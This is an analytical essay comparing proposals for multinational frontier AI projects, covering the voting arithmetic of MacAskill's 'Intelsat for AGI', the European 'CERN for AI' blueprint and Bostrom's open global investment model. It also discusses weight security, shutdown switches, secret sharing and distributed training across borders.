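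The Paris Call brought in three of the powers missing in September, but its terms were weaker. The September signatories had asked for mandatory testing, but developers in Paris agreed only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The proposed institution was replaced by a promise to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism" would help. The companies did commit to having ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that there were no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

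The incident also did not produce the allied coalition that MacAskill hopes for. Of the eight allies in his plan, only Canada and the Netherlands appear on the published lists for both documents. Australia and Germany signed in September, and Britain and Japan in November. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure and the testing of advanced AI, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explicitly creates no rights or obligations.

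One joint project did gain a member that autumn. In October, Canada agreed to join EuroHPC, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, as part of a broad partnership with the European Commission (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) presents the deal as an alliance that does not depend on Washington. If a shock contributed, it was more plausibly the American order of June than the July break-in, but the deal can be explained without either. Canada had already contributed €99.3 million to join Horizon Europe, the EU's general research programme, and Britain had earlier taken the same route, joining EuroHPC through its association with Horizon Europe.

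EFAI also has the backing of more states than the Frontier AI Initiative, from which it seems to have grown. But the original plan predates the break-in, and EFAI's purpose is to develop European AI, not to place dangerous models under joint control.

No existing frontier AI project widened its ownership or governance in response to the break-in. This is one case, and the harm was limited. A worse incident could have a larger effect, particularly if governments had a treaty ready to sign. In 2026 they had declarations ready, which required little of them. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency. That would give governments another date to work towards, but they would still have no multinational project to join.

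## Shares of ownership and votes

A government that joins a consortium gets a share of it and usually some votes. How much control the share brings depends on the majority required, who else may vote and which groups of members can block a decision. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is the only consortium plan with enough numbers to work this out, and the control its members would have differs a good deal from their percentages.

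### Who would own the project

Forethought's note divides the equity as follows:

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| States in good standing (non-members that obey the training limits) | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

The founders would pay in proportion to their equity. The note does not say how the eight allies would split their 15%. Equal shares would be about 1.9% each.

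MacAskill defends the American majority on the grounds that it reflects American dominance, especially in AI, and is needed to get the United States to take part. The United States would get half as much if shares followed economic size, since Bostrom puts its share of world output at 26%. It could ask for a larger majority based on computing power, since Abecassis and colleagues estimate that it controls about 75% of the world's AI compute.

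A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, favours fixed voting power for each country in the coalition and rejects both one vote per country and one vote per person. The United States would lose its majority under either of those rules. Among the nine founders, it would have 11% of the votes with one vote per country and about 45% with one vote per person.

The project would have a board of governors, with a seat for every country that had contributed more than 1% of the investment. This could exclude New Zealand, even though it would be a founder. Its economy is only a little over 1% of the eight allies' combined output, so if the allies split their 15% by economic size, New Zealand would hold about 0.2%.

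### Ordinary and major decisions

Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States would have at least 52% of the votes, so it would win all of these even if all the other holders voted against it. MacAskill accepts this because it makes the project more feasible and its decisions faster. The allies' formal influence therefore depends on which decisions count as major and need two thirds of the votes.

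The main text of the note gives three examples of decisions that would need a two-thirds majority: the fundamental goals that developers train into the AI, the release of model weights, and deployment. The draft treaty adds the choice of company to build AGI, the transfer of intellectual property to companies, the exclusion of a willing applicant, rulings on whether a non-member is in good standing, amendments to the treaty, and enforcement. The project's scaling policy, which would presumably set the safety measures required as models grow more capable, would also need two thirds.

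Members would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10^27 FLOP, and the project could change that limit. Neither decision is on the list of major decisions, so the United States could use its ordinary majority to approve a large run by an American company and refuse one in Germany or Japan. The draft requires oversight of approved runs to verify that the resulting model could not meaningfully automate AI research, but it does not say who would oversee them. The budget and the size of the project's own training runs are not on the list either, whereas Intelsat's interim rules gave the partners some say over the budget.

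### When the United States could reach two thirds alone

Suppose first that every share carries a vote. A major decision then needs 66.7% of the total, and the United States and all eight allies together have

52 + 15 = 67%,

which is just enough. If any ally with more than a third of a percentage point refused, the United States would have to find votes among the later members. But the later members and the states in good standing could not stop the founders, because their 33% falls just short of the third they would need to block a decision.

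One large buyer could upset this balance, since the draft does not limit how much a single country may buy. If China bought the whole 23%, it and the United States would have 75% of the votes and could reach two thirds without any ally. China and the eight allies could also block the United States with their combined 38%. China's vote would then matter more than those of all the allies together, so the United States would be unlikely to sell China close to that much.

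In practice, many of the shares might carry no vote, because they were unsold or belonged to companies or individuals. If the two thirds are counted among the votes that remain, the United States reaches them alone whenever the total is no more than

52 ÷ ⅔ = 78 points.

It is therefore enough for 22 of the 100 points to carry no vote. If all 23% were unsold or held by companies, the American share of the vote would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%.

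The position of the states in good standing is uncertain. The note reserves voting rights for countries, which suggests that these countries would vote with their 10%. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, and these states would not be members. They would not have invested either, so they could not qualify for the board. The United States would be stronger still if they had no votes:

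| Who votes | Total points | American share | What the US still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |
| Founders and states in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Founders and countries that have bought the full 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 points |
| All of these | 100 | 52% | 14.7 points |

The project would begin in one of the first two rows, because it would not yet have sold any of the 23%. To end American control, other countries would have to buy just over 11% of the equity in the first case, or just over 1% in the second. The United States would control those sales and could delay them.

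Meanwhile, it could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty to abolish the deadline for the permanent arrangements or change the voting shares. The two-thirds requirement would not protect the allies in the project's first years, when members would choose the company and set limits on what the AI is trained to do.

The rule could also mean two thirds of all the equity, whether or not the holders can vote. The United States would then always need 14.7 more points. Before the first sale, if states in good standing had no votes, only the allies could supply those points, and any ally with more than a third of a point would have a veto. The treaty could therefore let the United States decide alone or let almost any ally stop it, depending on what the two thirds are measured against. The draft's wording, "vote share", fits the earlier reading better, but negotiators would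 have to settle the question explicitly.

### The founder rule

In the note's summary and its detailed table of proposals, a major decision would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this second test, probably by oversight, since MacAskill presents the note as work in progress and also wants two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone can decrypt the model weights. Still, under the first reading, the founder rule would be the only limit on the United States at the start.

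Two thirds of the nine founders is six, so the United States would need the support of five of its eight allies, and any four of them could block it. New Zealand would count for as much as the United States, regardless of the size of their shares.

The eight allies fall into two natural groups of four, America's Five Eyes partners and the chip states. Either group could block a major decision by voting together, so the United States would need the support of at least one member of each. The three European founders would need one more ally to block a decision.

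The founder rule would apply in addition to the vote count. If every share voted and the allies had equal shares, the United States and five allies would have 61.4% of the votes and still need 5.3 percentage points from other countries. This would give later members some influence, but only once they had bought a substantial part of the equity.

Even with the rule, the allies could block major decisions but could never pass one against American opposition, because all the other holders together have at most 48% of the votes. Enforcement is a major decision, so if the United States broke the treaty, it could veto its own punishment. Excluding the accused country from the vote would fix this, but the United States might not sign a treaty that allowed its partners to judge it.

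The draft also does not specify whether "deploy" includes using a model inside the project. Four allies could block a release to customers, but internal use could matter more if the model were good enough to speed up AI research. The scaling policy might cover internal use, but that policy needs only two thirds of the votes.

So the allies' protection depends mainly on one sentence that is missing from the draft treaty. They would do well to insist on including it, and on adding sales of shares, the training limit and the internal use of powerful models to the list of major decisions. Each addition would also make the project slower and less attractive to the United States, which MacAskill thinks might join because it would control most decisions.

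### Votes in the European plan

The Centre for Future Generations would give control of its "CERN for AI" to a Member Representative Board, where each full member would have one representative. These would be political appointees. The Centre considered appointing scientists and industry leaders instead but thought that governments would then exert their influence behind the scenes. The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve major decisions about scaling up research programmes and releasing models. It would leave daily management to the director and receive quarterly reports.

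The other members would have to approve each government's nominee by a supermajority, so a minority of governments could block another's choice. The Centre wants this rule for efficiency and broad support, but a government that paid billions would probably object to it.

Votes could be "partly weighted" by each country's investment, with a weighted supermajority for major decisions. The Centre does not give the weights, which would affect how many countries it takes to block a decision. Suppose there are 33 members and a major decision needs two thirds of the vote, so more than a third can block it. Germany pays 20% of the members' contributions, France and Britain 15% each, and Italy 10%. If votes were based only on contributions, Germany and France could block a decision with 35%. If half the votes were shared equally and half were based on contributions, those two would have 20.5%, and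 it would take all four countries to block a decision, with 36.1%. If all votes were shared equally, it would take 12 countries.

The blueprint also suggests a seat for the European Commission, which would break ties. This power would rarely matter, because a vote that needs a supermajority either reaches the threshold or fails, and weighted votes seldom come out exactly equal. The EU budget would be one of the institution's main sources of money, so a tie-breaking seat looks like a poor return. The Commission would probably ask for votes in proportion to what the EU paid, which would reduce everyone else's share of the votes.

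The Centre suggests requiring a separate supermajority of founders for strategic decisions. This is similar to MacAskill's double test, although no founder in the European plan has anything like 52%. But if each founder had one vote and the threshold were two thirds, the 27 EU states could pass anything without Britain, Switzerland and Canada, although any large split within the EU would make those three countries' votes valuable.

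### Plans without voting rules

Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would vote in MAGIC. They promise states a meaningful influence over AI development and an equitable share of its benefits, and want early, credible commitments that every nation can take part. For security reasons, they suggest broad participation in the ban on outside development but narrow participation in the most advanced research. They give no rule for deciding when MAGIC's systems are safe enough to make more powerful, or when to lower the limit on everyone else's training runs, so a state cannot tell what it would get for giving up its own projects.

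Abecassis and colleagues also say nothing about votes in their blueprint, although they say more about management. They want governments to oversee a leadership that can act on its own, because seeking consensus has slowed some earlier multinational projects. They mention licensing rights that grow with a member's contribution, but do not say whether votes should grow as well. They leave such choices to the founding members, which is sensible because the proposal does not name those members.

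But some of the benefits they expect depend on the answer. They argue that a partnership would be less able than a single state to withhold its technology from others, because its members would have different interests. That holds if several members must agree before the partnership can restrict access. If one member had a majority, or if each had a veto over releasing anything, the partnership could be as restrictive as a national project.

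### Open global investment

Bostrom's open global investment model gives foreigners a stake in AGI through shares in the companies that develop it, without their governments joining any organisation. The host government, most likely the United States, could stop the companies from deploying or even developing dangerous systems. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

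In the single-company version, the host could subsidize its chosen company, waive competition rules so that the company could buy its rivals, and restrict other developers' access to chips. The multi-company version would be closer to current arrangements. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

Profits and votes could be separated. As an illustration, he describes Class A shares with one vote each, which anyone could buy, Class B shares with ten votes and Class C shares with a thousand. The last two might be open only to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI, and founders and other key parties might receive the Class C shares. The effect on control could be extreme. If Class C made up a thousandth of all shares and the rest were Class A, its holders would have

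0.001 × 1,000 ÷ (0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999) ≈ 50.03%

of the votes. A foreign government that owned 20% of the company through Class A shares would have about 10%. These numbers are only an example, but arrangements of this general kind already exist. Bostrom notes that Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded while a few people hold the controlling stakes.

He argues that the model would still spread ownership more widely than a national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). An AGI project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have a global coefficient of 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. He estimates the figure for stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

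This is a modest advantage, and it assumes that people would own AGI companies in the same pattern as other stocks. Founders and early investors usually own large parts of young companies, so the true figure might equal or exceed that for the national project. The geographical spread is a better argument for the model, since 95.8% of humanity would have no stake in an American state project. Taxes on profits and dividends would spread the gains further, mainly within the host country but also in the countries where shareholders live.

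### Protection against seizure

Foreigners would invest only if they expected to keep what they had bought, and a government would be tempted to seize a company that controlled AGI. Bostrom suggests several defences. Officials could repeat their promises regularly and put them into laws or treaties. The company could use the methods of oil and mining firms in unstable countries, such as holding some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries. It could also place data centres abroad, so that no single government could seize everything.

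Another defence would let foreign governments switch off the data centres in the United States. Each government would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and six had to withhold their messages to shut the data centres down, at least four messages would be needed to keep them running, and no country could halt the company alone. But a government that had occupied a data centre might be able to remove the mechanism, unless the chips themselves resisted tampering.

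The proposal relies most on investors to prevent nationalisation. Politically powerful shareholders at home and abroad would have personal reasons to resist it. Companies already do something similar in countries with weak courts, where they bring in prominent local families as partners.

The model relies on American property law, which Bostrom thinks may provide a firmer legal basis than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, which leaves the other countries with no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. Bostrom acknowledges exceptions, including emergency laws that let the government freeze foreigners' assets.

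One of his own examples shows the weakness of relying on compensation. The United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of an 1868 treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the taking illegal and awarded $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. A government that lost its stake in AGI might likewise win a lawsuit long after the money had stopped mattering. This protection would be adequate for shareholders who mainly want a financial return, but not for governments worried about their sovereignty.

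### Why the model suits short timelines

If AGI is only a few years away, there may not be time to negotiate and ratify a treaty, raise public money and build an organisation. Company law and stock markets already exist, and private investors could supply the capital. The managers and owners of AI companies would also rather sell shares than see a government project replace them. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, an overview that combines Bostrom's views with its authors' judgements, estimates that open global investment would take months to set up, while an AI version of CERN or Intelsat would take years.

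That contrast is somewhat too sharp. EuroHPC, the European supercomputer body, began work ten months after its formal proposal, according to the Centre for Future Generations, because EU law already provided for organisations of its type. A consortium that needed a new treaty would take much longer. Governments could have an ordinary shareholding within months, but the most complete version of Bostrom's model would take more time because it includes anti-seizure laws, tax concessions and international pledges.

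He also expects regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly. Rules take time to write, and many decisions would depend on the judgement of whoever was in charge at the time. He therefore suggests close contact between the company and its host government, through regular meetings, officials stationed inside the company or a formal partnership. A treaty could later strengthen the company's legal position and set international rules. The company would remain the developer, so the treaty would not hand control to the states.

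### How little a foreign shareholder would control

The faster events moved, the more the decisions would fall to company managers and the host government. Replying to critics, Bostrom calls this "a dual veto structure", since a new system could go ahead only if both the company and its government approved. He thinks this is safer than a government project, where the government alone decides. But a foreign government has no veto in either case. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* likewise puts the host government and the heads of the AI laboratories in control of Bostrom's project, and participating governments in control of an "Intelsat for AGI".

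In principle, foreigners could win control by buying enough shares. Bostrom suggests limiting any one country to 20% of the shares, which would let three governments hold 60% between them, a majority if all shares had equal votes. The United States would be very unlikely to allow that. Its committee on foreign investment can block purchases or attach conditions, and for companies that do defence work it may limit foreigners' voting rights and access to information. Bostrom warns that AGI companies may become more vulnerable to nationalisation than defence contractors, especially if they become central to national security.

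Investors do not always get a vote, even in private deals. Wei Dai, a critic of the model, had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Dai recalled that the manager of a special investment vehicle would have received the votes attached to the shares.

Owning shares also does not guarantee access to a company's models. In June 2026, an American order against Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to two models without taking anyone's shares. A foreign government that owned a fifth of the company would have kept its investment but lost the use of the models, and a constitutional right to compensation for seized property would probably not have helped. Bostrom foresees such restrictions and concedes that rivals such as China might keep building their own AI even if they had large holdings in American companies.

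He counters that foreign governments would have even less influence over a purely American state project or a closely held company. They could still regulate AI products in their own markets, use diplomacy or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. If the company had a legal duty to serve the public, shareholders might be able to sue it in American courts for neglecting that duty. This is a fair reply to people who favour nationalisation, but most of these measures do not depend on owning shares.

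Wei Dai also objects that the model would reward founders and early investors for making AI more dangerous. Bostrom answers that these people acted under the existing rules and that society should not confiscate their gains afterwards. He would accept higher taxes on very large fortunes, such as an extra 10% on income above $1 trillion.

With the founder rule, a 1.9% share of MacAskill's consortium would give an American ally more control than 20% of Bostrom's company, because the ally, together with three others, could stop a model's release. Without the founder rule, the choice is much closer. A government can buy shares in Bostrom's company without American agreement to a treaty, and can do so while it negotiates for something better. If the talks failed, it would still collect its part of the profits, but the host government and the company would decide which models it could use.

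## What stays national and what is pooled

A member's vote covers only what the consortium controls. Hausenloy and colleagues would give their consortium, MAGIC, control of nearly everything. The other detailed plans leave parts of the work to states and their companies, but they differ on which parts.

### From chips to armed forces

Under all of these plans, the consortium would buy chips from existing suppliers rather than manufacture them. Forethought argues that governments could order very large numbers in advance, which would make it less risky for Nvidia and TSMC to expand. The Centre for Future Generations would add joint research on hardware, including chips that use less energy and tamper-resistant features that help verify how people use the chips.

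All the plans pool data centres to some extent. Abecassis and colleagues want a few core sites, fewer than there are member states, because a frontier laboratory needs many good researchers in one place. They would let the partnership rent computing power at first but have it move off foreign-owned machines over time. EFAI pools less, since its members keep their machines and share only computing time on them.

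Data is harder to pool. Much of the world's useful data is private, and *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) notes that many owners cannot or will not bear the costs of sending it to a central store. Examples include hospitals and ministries. Federated learning avoids the transfer because each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. Abecassis and colleagues point to work on this by GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol. The Centre for Future Generations prefers to pool some data outright, such as anonymised health records from many Europeans.

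Pre-training is the only step that would be done jointly under every plan. The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues suggests that members' own AI companies could specialise in post-training and applications, building competing products on a shared base. Under Forethought's plan, the contractor would do both pre-training and post-training, within limits that the members set on the model's goals. One limit would prevent the model from being loyal to any single country or person.

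Leaving post-training to companies would preserve competition, but post-training determines how a model behaves and what it refuses to do. If thirty companies adapted the same base model, the consortium would have thirty sets of safeguards to check. The Centre for Future Generations proposes the clearest arrangements for such checks. An independent board would audit the institution's safety rules, and a separate unit would assess dangerous capabilities and pass its findings to national authorities. Forethought's draft treaty requires extensive testing but doesn't specify who would do it. Members' national institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, presumably could.

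The plans are vaguest about military use. Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership to strengthen its members' armed forces, but do not say whether one member could adapt the joint model for weapons if the others objected. If companies had the weights for post-training, a government could hire one of them to do this. Under Forethought's draft, members promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, but the draft has no rule on what their own forces may do with the models. The Centre for Future Generations lists defensive programmes, including automated cybersecurity and intelligence gathering, and would keep them under tight security.

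| Link | Forethought | Centre for Future Generations | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Bought from industry | Bought from industry, with joint research on new designs | Bought from industry, mostly American |
| Data centres | Pooled, half in the US and half in other founders' territory | Pooled on a few campuses | A few shared sites, linked to national ones |
| Data | Not specified | Some shared datasets | Labelling and some data pooled; sensitive data can stay at home |
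| Pre-training | Pooled | Pooled | Pooled |
| Post-training | Pooled | Pooled, with further adaptation by licensed companies | Left largely to members' companies |
| Safety testing | Joint policy, testers not named | Pooled, with an independent board | Not specified |
| Weights | Owned by the project, encrypted and divided | Published, licensed or kept, depending on risk | Founders decide; licensing assumed |
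| Inference | Remote access to models the project releases | Left to companies unless the model is too dangerous | Members decide |
| Military use | No rule for members' own forces | Defensive programmes under high security | Expected, without rules |

### Why countries gain more from sharing training than use

The blueprint's economic argument fits in two lines. Let *F* be the cost of training a model, *c* the yearly cost of serving one user, *n* the number of users in a country and *N* the number in the whole partnership. If members share the training bill by population, a country's cost for the first year is

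alone: *F* + *cn*

together: *F* × *n*/*N* + *cn*.

The second term is the same in both lines. Take the blueprint's projection of $6.6 billion for the leading run of 2028, a partnership of 300 million people, and a serving cost of $100 per person, which is only a round number for illustration:

| Country | Alone | In the partnership | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million people | $7.1 billion | $0.6 billion | 91% |
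| 80 million people | $14.6 billion | $9.8 billion | 33% |

Small countries gain the most from joining a consortium, and once they have joined, inference makes up most of their costs. They could reasonably leave inference to companies or national data centres, which can match capacity to local demand.

But this argument does not support leaving post-training to each member. The cost of post-training doesn't depend on the number of users either, so if ten companies each pay for a large programme, they repeat the waste that the partnership is meant to end. This duplication mattered less when post-training was cheap. A partnership could do the expensive general part, such as teaching the model to reason, and leave companies to adapt the model to particular industries.

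Training and inference also overlap more than the formula suggests. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* points out that developers now spend much of their training compute on having models produce practice data and attempt problems. This work is easier to spread across sites than pre-training, so national data centres built for inference could do some of it when local demand is low.

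### Security tiers and release stages

The Centre for Future Generations would divide its institution into two security tiers. Juijn and colleagues define them with a scale from the American think tank RAND, which matches five levels of security to attackers with different budgets:

| Security level | Attack it should stop | Attacker's rough budget | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | $1,000 | Lower |
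| 2 | Most opportunistic professional attacks | $10,000 | Lower |
| 3 | Crime syndicates or insiders | $1 million | Upper |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | $10 million | Upper |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by those powers | $1 billion | Perhaps later |

Most research, including work on how models function, would take place in the lower tier. Universities and companies across Europe could take part, which would also spread funding among member states. The upper tier would hold models that exceeded internal risk thresholds, and dedicated teams would work on them in secure facilities with little outside help. A government that wanted access would itself have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.

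The upper tier looks too weak for a frontier project. Juijn and colleagues expect attackers with budgets of $1 million to $10 million and ask for level 3 protection of the weights as the immediate priority. A foreign government might spend far more to steal a model that cost tens of billions to develop. Even $1 billion would be less than 3% of the institution's planned three-year budget. Forethought's draft treaty calls for models that nobody can steal "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks", which corresponds to level 5. Juijn and colleagues accept that the institution may have to move to level 5 later, but by then a thief could already have the earlier models and the methods behind them.

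The release plan has three stages, and a model's risks determine which one applies. The institution would publish the weights of its early models so small companies could build on them. If publication became too dangerous, for instance because a model could help people make biological weapons, the institution would license the weights to qualified companies in return for funding. Those companies could adapt the model and serve it to customers. For models that posed extreme security risks, the institution would keep the weights and sell access through its own service.

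The national share of the work would shrink as AI improved. In the first two stages, companies in member states could do their own post-training and inference, but in the last stage the institution would do nearly all of it. The institution would need many more chips, because it would be serving the customers itself. The Centre expects this service to earn more than the research costs, and proposes to find ways of sharing the surplus among members. A country that had joined to build up its own AI companies might still feel cheated.

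The licensing stage would be the hardest to secure. Every licensed company would have a complete copy of the weights, so the weights would be only as secure as they were at the least secure company. The institution also could not recall a published model if researchers later found a dangerous use for it.

### Keeping the host from taking over

The main worry in Forethought's plan is that the United States will build AGI with its allies' help and then seize it. To guard against this, the project would place half of its computing power in other founding states, give the leaders of all founding states access to switches that shut down the data centres, and distribute parts of the encrypted model weights to the founders.

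Putting half of the data centres abroad would not prevent a takeover by itself. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the American half would be more than enough. Losing the other half would roughly double the length of the next training run, unless Washington made up the difference with chips from private companies. However, the rule would let the allies run the model on machines that Washington didn't control, if they had a copy of it.

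Forethought does not say whether one founder could use the shutdown switches alone. If it could, the project would be only as reliable as its least reliable member, and a hacker who got into one government's system could stop the whole project. If several founders had to agree, as in Bostrom's scheme, the switches would be safer but slower. In both cases, the host could try to remove the switches before they were used.

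MacAskill concedes in a footnote to the newsletter edition that the United States may refuse such switches. The fallback is to let each founder own a fixed fraction of the chips and destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. The United States would find this easier to accept because its allies could not touch the American chips. That also makes it a weaker safeguard, since the allies could make a takeover harder but could not stop it.

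### Six keys out of nine

Forethought suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, to keep the weights unreadable unless six of the nine founders agree. The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose any two of three people should be able to recover a secret number, 7. Each person gets one point on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The points could be (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two people can combine their points to find the line and the 7, but one person alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

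For six of nine, the line becomes a curve:

*y* = *K* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵.

*K* is the key that decrypts the weights, and the other five coefficients are random. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points determine the curve and therefore *K*, but with five points every value of *K* is still equally likely. In practice, computers use remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true. The founders need to split only the key, which is a few dozen bytes long, and can store the encrypted weights anywhere. If they lost three of the points, the other six would still be enough to recover the key.

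As with the founder rule, the United States would need five allies to unlock the model. But 28 of the 84 possible groups of six do not include the United States. Six allies could therefore decrypt the model and run it on the half of the computing power outside America, regardless of the voting rules. The United States might object to this more than to the switches. The project could prevent it by encrypting the weights a second time with a key that only the United States held, but the United States could then block access by itself.

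Secret sharing protects weights in storage, but a chip needs the actual numbers to train or run a model. During training, the weights are in the memory of thousands of chips for months, and the founders cannot lock them away until it is over. Once six founders had agreed to run the model in an American data centre, its operators could try to copy the decrypted weights, and the founders could not undo this by withdrawing their consent. Secret sharing would work best for a finished model that nobody was using, and would be weakest in the case that worries Forethought, when the United States takes control of data centres where AGI is already running.

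The weights would be much harder to copy if chips resisted tampering and kept the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. Abecassis and colleagues distrust foreign data centres partly because whoever runs the machines can exploit physical access, but they say progress on such chips could change their view.

Another approach is to never keep all the weights in one place. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a model into consecutive blocks and gives each participant only some of them. Every so often, the system picks a random matrix, multiplies the weights at the end of one block by it, and multiplies those at the start of the next block by its inverse. The two changes cancel out, so the model works as before, but blocks that a thief copied at different times don't work together. In tests on models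 with up to about a billion weights, making the change every 30 seconds slowed inference by 3%. Repairing a mismatched model took at least 60% as much training data as training a new one from scratch.

The authors designed this for large networks of strangers in which no attacker has more than a small part of the computing power. A host with half of it is another matter. If the system had ten blocks, kept eight copies of each and placed them at random, the chance that the American half held every block at once would be

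(1 − 0.5⁸)¹⁰ ≈ 96%.

The project would have to keep certain blocks out of the United States. Each side could then stop the model by disconnecting its own machines, without any special switch. But a model generates one word or part of a word at a time, and each would require a round trip across the Atlantic. By Epoch AI's figure of five microseconds per kilometre of fibre, a round trip between sites 6,000 km apart takes 60 milliseconds, which limits each answer to about 16 of these words or word parts a second. Many users could share the system, and some work isn't urgent, but commercial customers would probably prefer something faster.

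### Training across borders

Juijn and colleagues wanted no more than five campuses, because chips in a large training run constantly exchange data and work less efficiently when they are far apart. Research since 2024 has weakened this argument. By mid-2025 several AI companies were training models across multiple data centres, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity at one site, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

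Epoch AI worked out what a very large training run would need if it were spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fibre. Every site would hold a full copy of the model and process part of each batch of data. After about five seconds, the sites would combine their results and update all the copies, which would take less than a quarter of a second. A 100-day run would therefore take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centres would cost to build.

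This design would not extend easily across an ocean, because it needs links of 6 million gigabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a modern transatlantic cable. Europe could use it on land. The Future Society suggests connecting the EU's planned gigafactories with a high-capacity fibre loop so that they can train models together. Under the same assumptions as before, seven sites could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about three weeks, instead of the five months one site would need. Dividing the EU's money among seven sites would then do less harm, if the companies running them agreed to reserve their machines for the same period.

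Other methods reduce traffic by letting each site train longer before sharing its results. Google has gone furthest with a system that Douillard describes in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026). Groups of chips work at their own pace and exchange updates without waiting for each other, so a breakdown in one place does not stop the rest. In a simulation with eight data centres, the bandwidth needed fell from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. Google then trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In tests with its Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% with conventional training. The system can also combine different generations of chips, which would suit a consortium whose members had bought theirs at different times.

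If traffic grew in proportion to model size, a model with two trillion parameters would need less than 1,000 gigabits a second, or under half a percent of MAREA's capacity. This extrapolates far beyond most successful experiments, which have used much smaller models. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports matching centralised training with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that nobody has clearly measured how costs change as models and distances grow. In the largest test that Epoch AI mentions, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart, slightly more than the distance from London to Berlin.

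A consortium probably does not need to put all its chips in one country. It would still have to lay cables across borders and get permits in several countries, and Epoch AI expects companies to choose single large sites as long as they can get enough power. Training over the ordinary internet is further behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds it technically feasible at the frontier and growing about twentyfold a year, but unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

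Distributed training also worsens the host problem in one respect. In Epoch AI's design, and in the original form of the method that Google built on, every site has a complete copy of the weights. If a consortium trained a model this way in nine countries, all nine governments would have a chance to copy it. The allies might welcome that as protection against an American takeover, but it would defeat the purpose of dividing the key.

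### Do more members mean more leaks?

Every new member brings officials, researchers and buildings through which secrets can escape. Forethought concedes that an international project might be harder to secure than an American one for this reason. Suppose each country with full access has a 2% chance of a serious leak in any year, independently of the others. With nine such countries, the chance of at least one leak is

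1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%.

If only three have full access, it falls to 6%. The 2% is invented, but the comparison shows why most plans limit access more strictly than membership. The Centre for Future Generations reserves its upper tier for full members, and Forethought would give each founder a part of the weights that is useless on its own.

History gives some support to both sides. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with the British mission, but Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who did the same, were Americans.

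The objection is also weaker when the alternative is private development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. A consortium would get that help from several intelligence services. It could also make strict security a condition of membership and of every contract. If it were the only frontier developer, it could take precautions that slow down research, because it would not be racing anyone.

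A country with a share in the project also has less reason to spy on it or build a rival, and Forethought proposes paying even non-members that obey the rules, partly to discourage theft. The argument is persuasive for Germany or Japan, though they would probably not have attempted a major theft anyway. It is less persuasive for China or Russia, which have the most capable spies and might still prefer their own model to a small share of someone else's.

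How much a leak matters depends on the plan. If bridge powers were some months behind the leaders, a thief would get little from their model that it could not get elsewhere. But a sole developer of AGI could lose its monopoly in a single theft, and would then also lose the time to slow down for safety. Forethought's plan therefore needs much better security than the blueprint does, even though Forethought's would start with only nine members.

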